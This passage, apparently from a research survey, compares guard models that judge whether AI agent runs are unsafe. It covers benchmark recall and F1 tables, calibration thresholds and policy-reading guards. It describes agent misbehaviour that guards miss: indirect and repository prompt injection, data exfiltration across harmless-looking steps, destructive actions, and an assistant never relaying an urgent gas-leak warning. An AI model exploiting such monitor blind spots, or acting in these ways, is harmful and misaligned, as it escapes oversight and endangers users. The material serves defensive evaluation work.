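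The guard reached 86.4% accuracy and caught 95.2% of the unsafe runs. Two versions of AgentDoG, which trained on logs like ATBench's, scored 87.4% and 87.6%, a gap of only five or six runs out of 500. What the guard learned from OpenClaw therefore carried over well to general agents. Feng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the format. However, this version of ATBench seems much easier than the 1,000-run version, since GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on it and 69.0% on the larger one.

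Feng and colleagues also tested existing guards on AgentHazard, a set of tasks meant to draw out harmful behavior. OpenClaw carried out the tasks with each of four models.

| Guard | Unsafe runs caught, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.5% to 7.0% |
| AgentDoG (two versions) | 54.6% to 82.4% |
| BraveGuard (three versions) | 80.2% to 92.8% |

In Yang and colleagues' OpenClaw benchmark, Llama-Guard-3 had caught 40.2% of the unsafe runs and a different version of AgentDoG had caught 92.9%. That benchmark and the test here both cover OpenClaw, but they differ in their tasks and in how researchers produced and labeled the runs. Language models wrote the tool calls and results in the benchmark, whereas OpenClaw carried out the tasks here. AgentDoG's near-constant recall on OpenClaw and Codex may therefore not hold for runs from another source.

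The share of unsafe runs a detector catches can also depend on the model that drives the agent. The Llama-based version of AgentDoG caught 59.0% of unsafe runs when OpenClaw used GPT-5.5 and 82.4% when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a guard could miss more unsafe runs after a company switches models, even if the runtime and the guard stay the same.

BraveGuard's high scores deserve some caution because Feng led the work on both BraveGuard and the AgentHazard benchmark. The team did not train BraveGuard on AgentHazard's tasks, but similar ideas about what counts as dangerous may have shaped both.

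### Guards that read a written policy

A company could avoid retraining a guard for each product by giving the guard that product's rules along with the log. The guard would then only need to judge whether the run broke those rules. A coding agent's rules might forbid edits outside the project folder, and an assistant's might forbid messages to anyone outside the owner's contacts.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduced a guard of this kind, PolicyGuard-4B, and a benchmark that pairs agent trajectories with policies. The paper found that Llama Guard often labeled clear policy violations as safe. An action can break a company's rules without being harmful in general, so these labels aren't necessarily errors.

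In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of guard on one another's benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. A guard's score falls when it misses unsafe cases or raises false alarms.

| Guard | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Chat | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent runs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
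| PolicyGuard-4B | Agent runs with a policy | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | User-written policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

PolicyGuard's score drops sharply on ATBench partly because ATBench has no written policy for each run. Comparing the two policy benchmarks is fairer. DynaGuard scored 75.5 on its own benchmark, DynaBench, but 59.3 on the other, where it had to check agent trajectories, so a guard that can apply written rules may still have trouble judging what an agent did.

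Training on more policies helped only where the policies were similar. When Pham and colleagues added training policies from PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on that benchmark, but by less than half a point on each of the other two.

Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard on 1,000 cases, many written in several forms, such as a chat, an agent log and a conversation between agents. They present its ATBench score of 66.4, up from 9.8 for the model they started with, as evidence that it can handle unfamiliar formats. But a detector that flagged every ATBench run would also score 66.4. The risks were also familiar, since ATBench's 14 failure modes closely match the 14 in UniGuard's training logs under different names. Pham and colleagues make no claim about entirely new risks or tools.

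A company might let a guard decide only when it is confident and send the other cases to a person. The team set UniGuard's confidence threshold so that it would decide at least 80% of cases. Without special training to make its confidence reliable, it decided only 34% to 42% on the three benchmarks. With that training, it decided 73% to 78%. A threshold chosen on one product can therefore leave reviewers of another with far more work than planned.

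Newer guards choose which policy to apply before applying it. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes one that searches an editable tree of policies and was 93.7% accurate on 7,033 cases. *RePolicy* (2026) describes another that selects from a library of policies. Both designs would let a company add a rule for a new product. To test that, researchers would have to add policies after training and separately score the cases those policies cover.

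### What a detection score says about a category

Overall detection scores can't show whether Codex needed a separate category for repository artifact injection, because relabeling every such case as indirect prompt injection would not change a guard's verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe".

Recall by category is more informative. If guards caught injections in repository files about as often as injections on web pages, testers would have less reason to separate them. If guards regularly missed only the repository cases, a separate label would help developers find the weakness, even if both labels described the same basic failure. But low recall doesn't make a category a bad one. Data exfiltration is a clear category, yet BraveGuard did worse on it than on destructive actions in AgentHazard, probably because a leak can depend on several harmless-looking steps.

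An experiment by Feng and colleagues provides the best evidence that the categories themselves affect detection. A guard trained on runs generated from a fixed, hand-written taxonomy caught 61.5% of unsafe OpenClaw runs. It caught 79.6% when the taxonomy included threats from recent research, and 91.3% when the team also added cases like those the guard had missed. The training runs also changed at each stage, so the new categories may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that a guard trained on an outdated taxonomy can miss some risks.

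Some gaps would not appear in any of these scores. According to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), guards and their benchmarks mostly check for forbidden actions, not for failures to take required ones. If a personal assistant reads an urgent message about a gas leak and never tells its owner, it has taken no forbidden action, so a guard could classify the run as safe.
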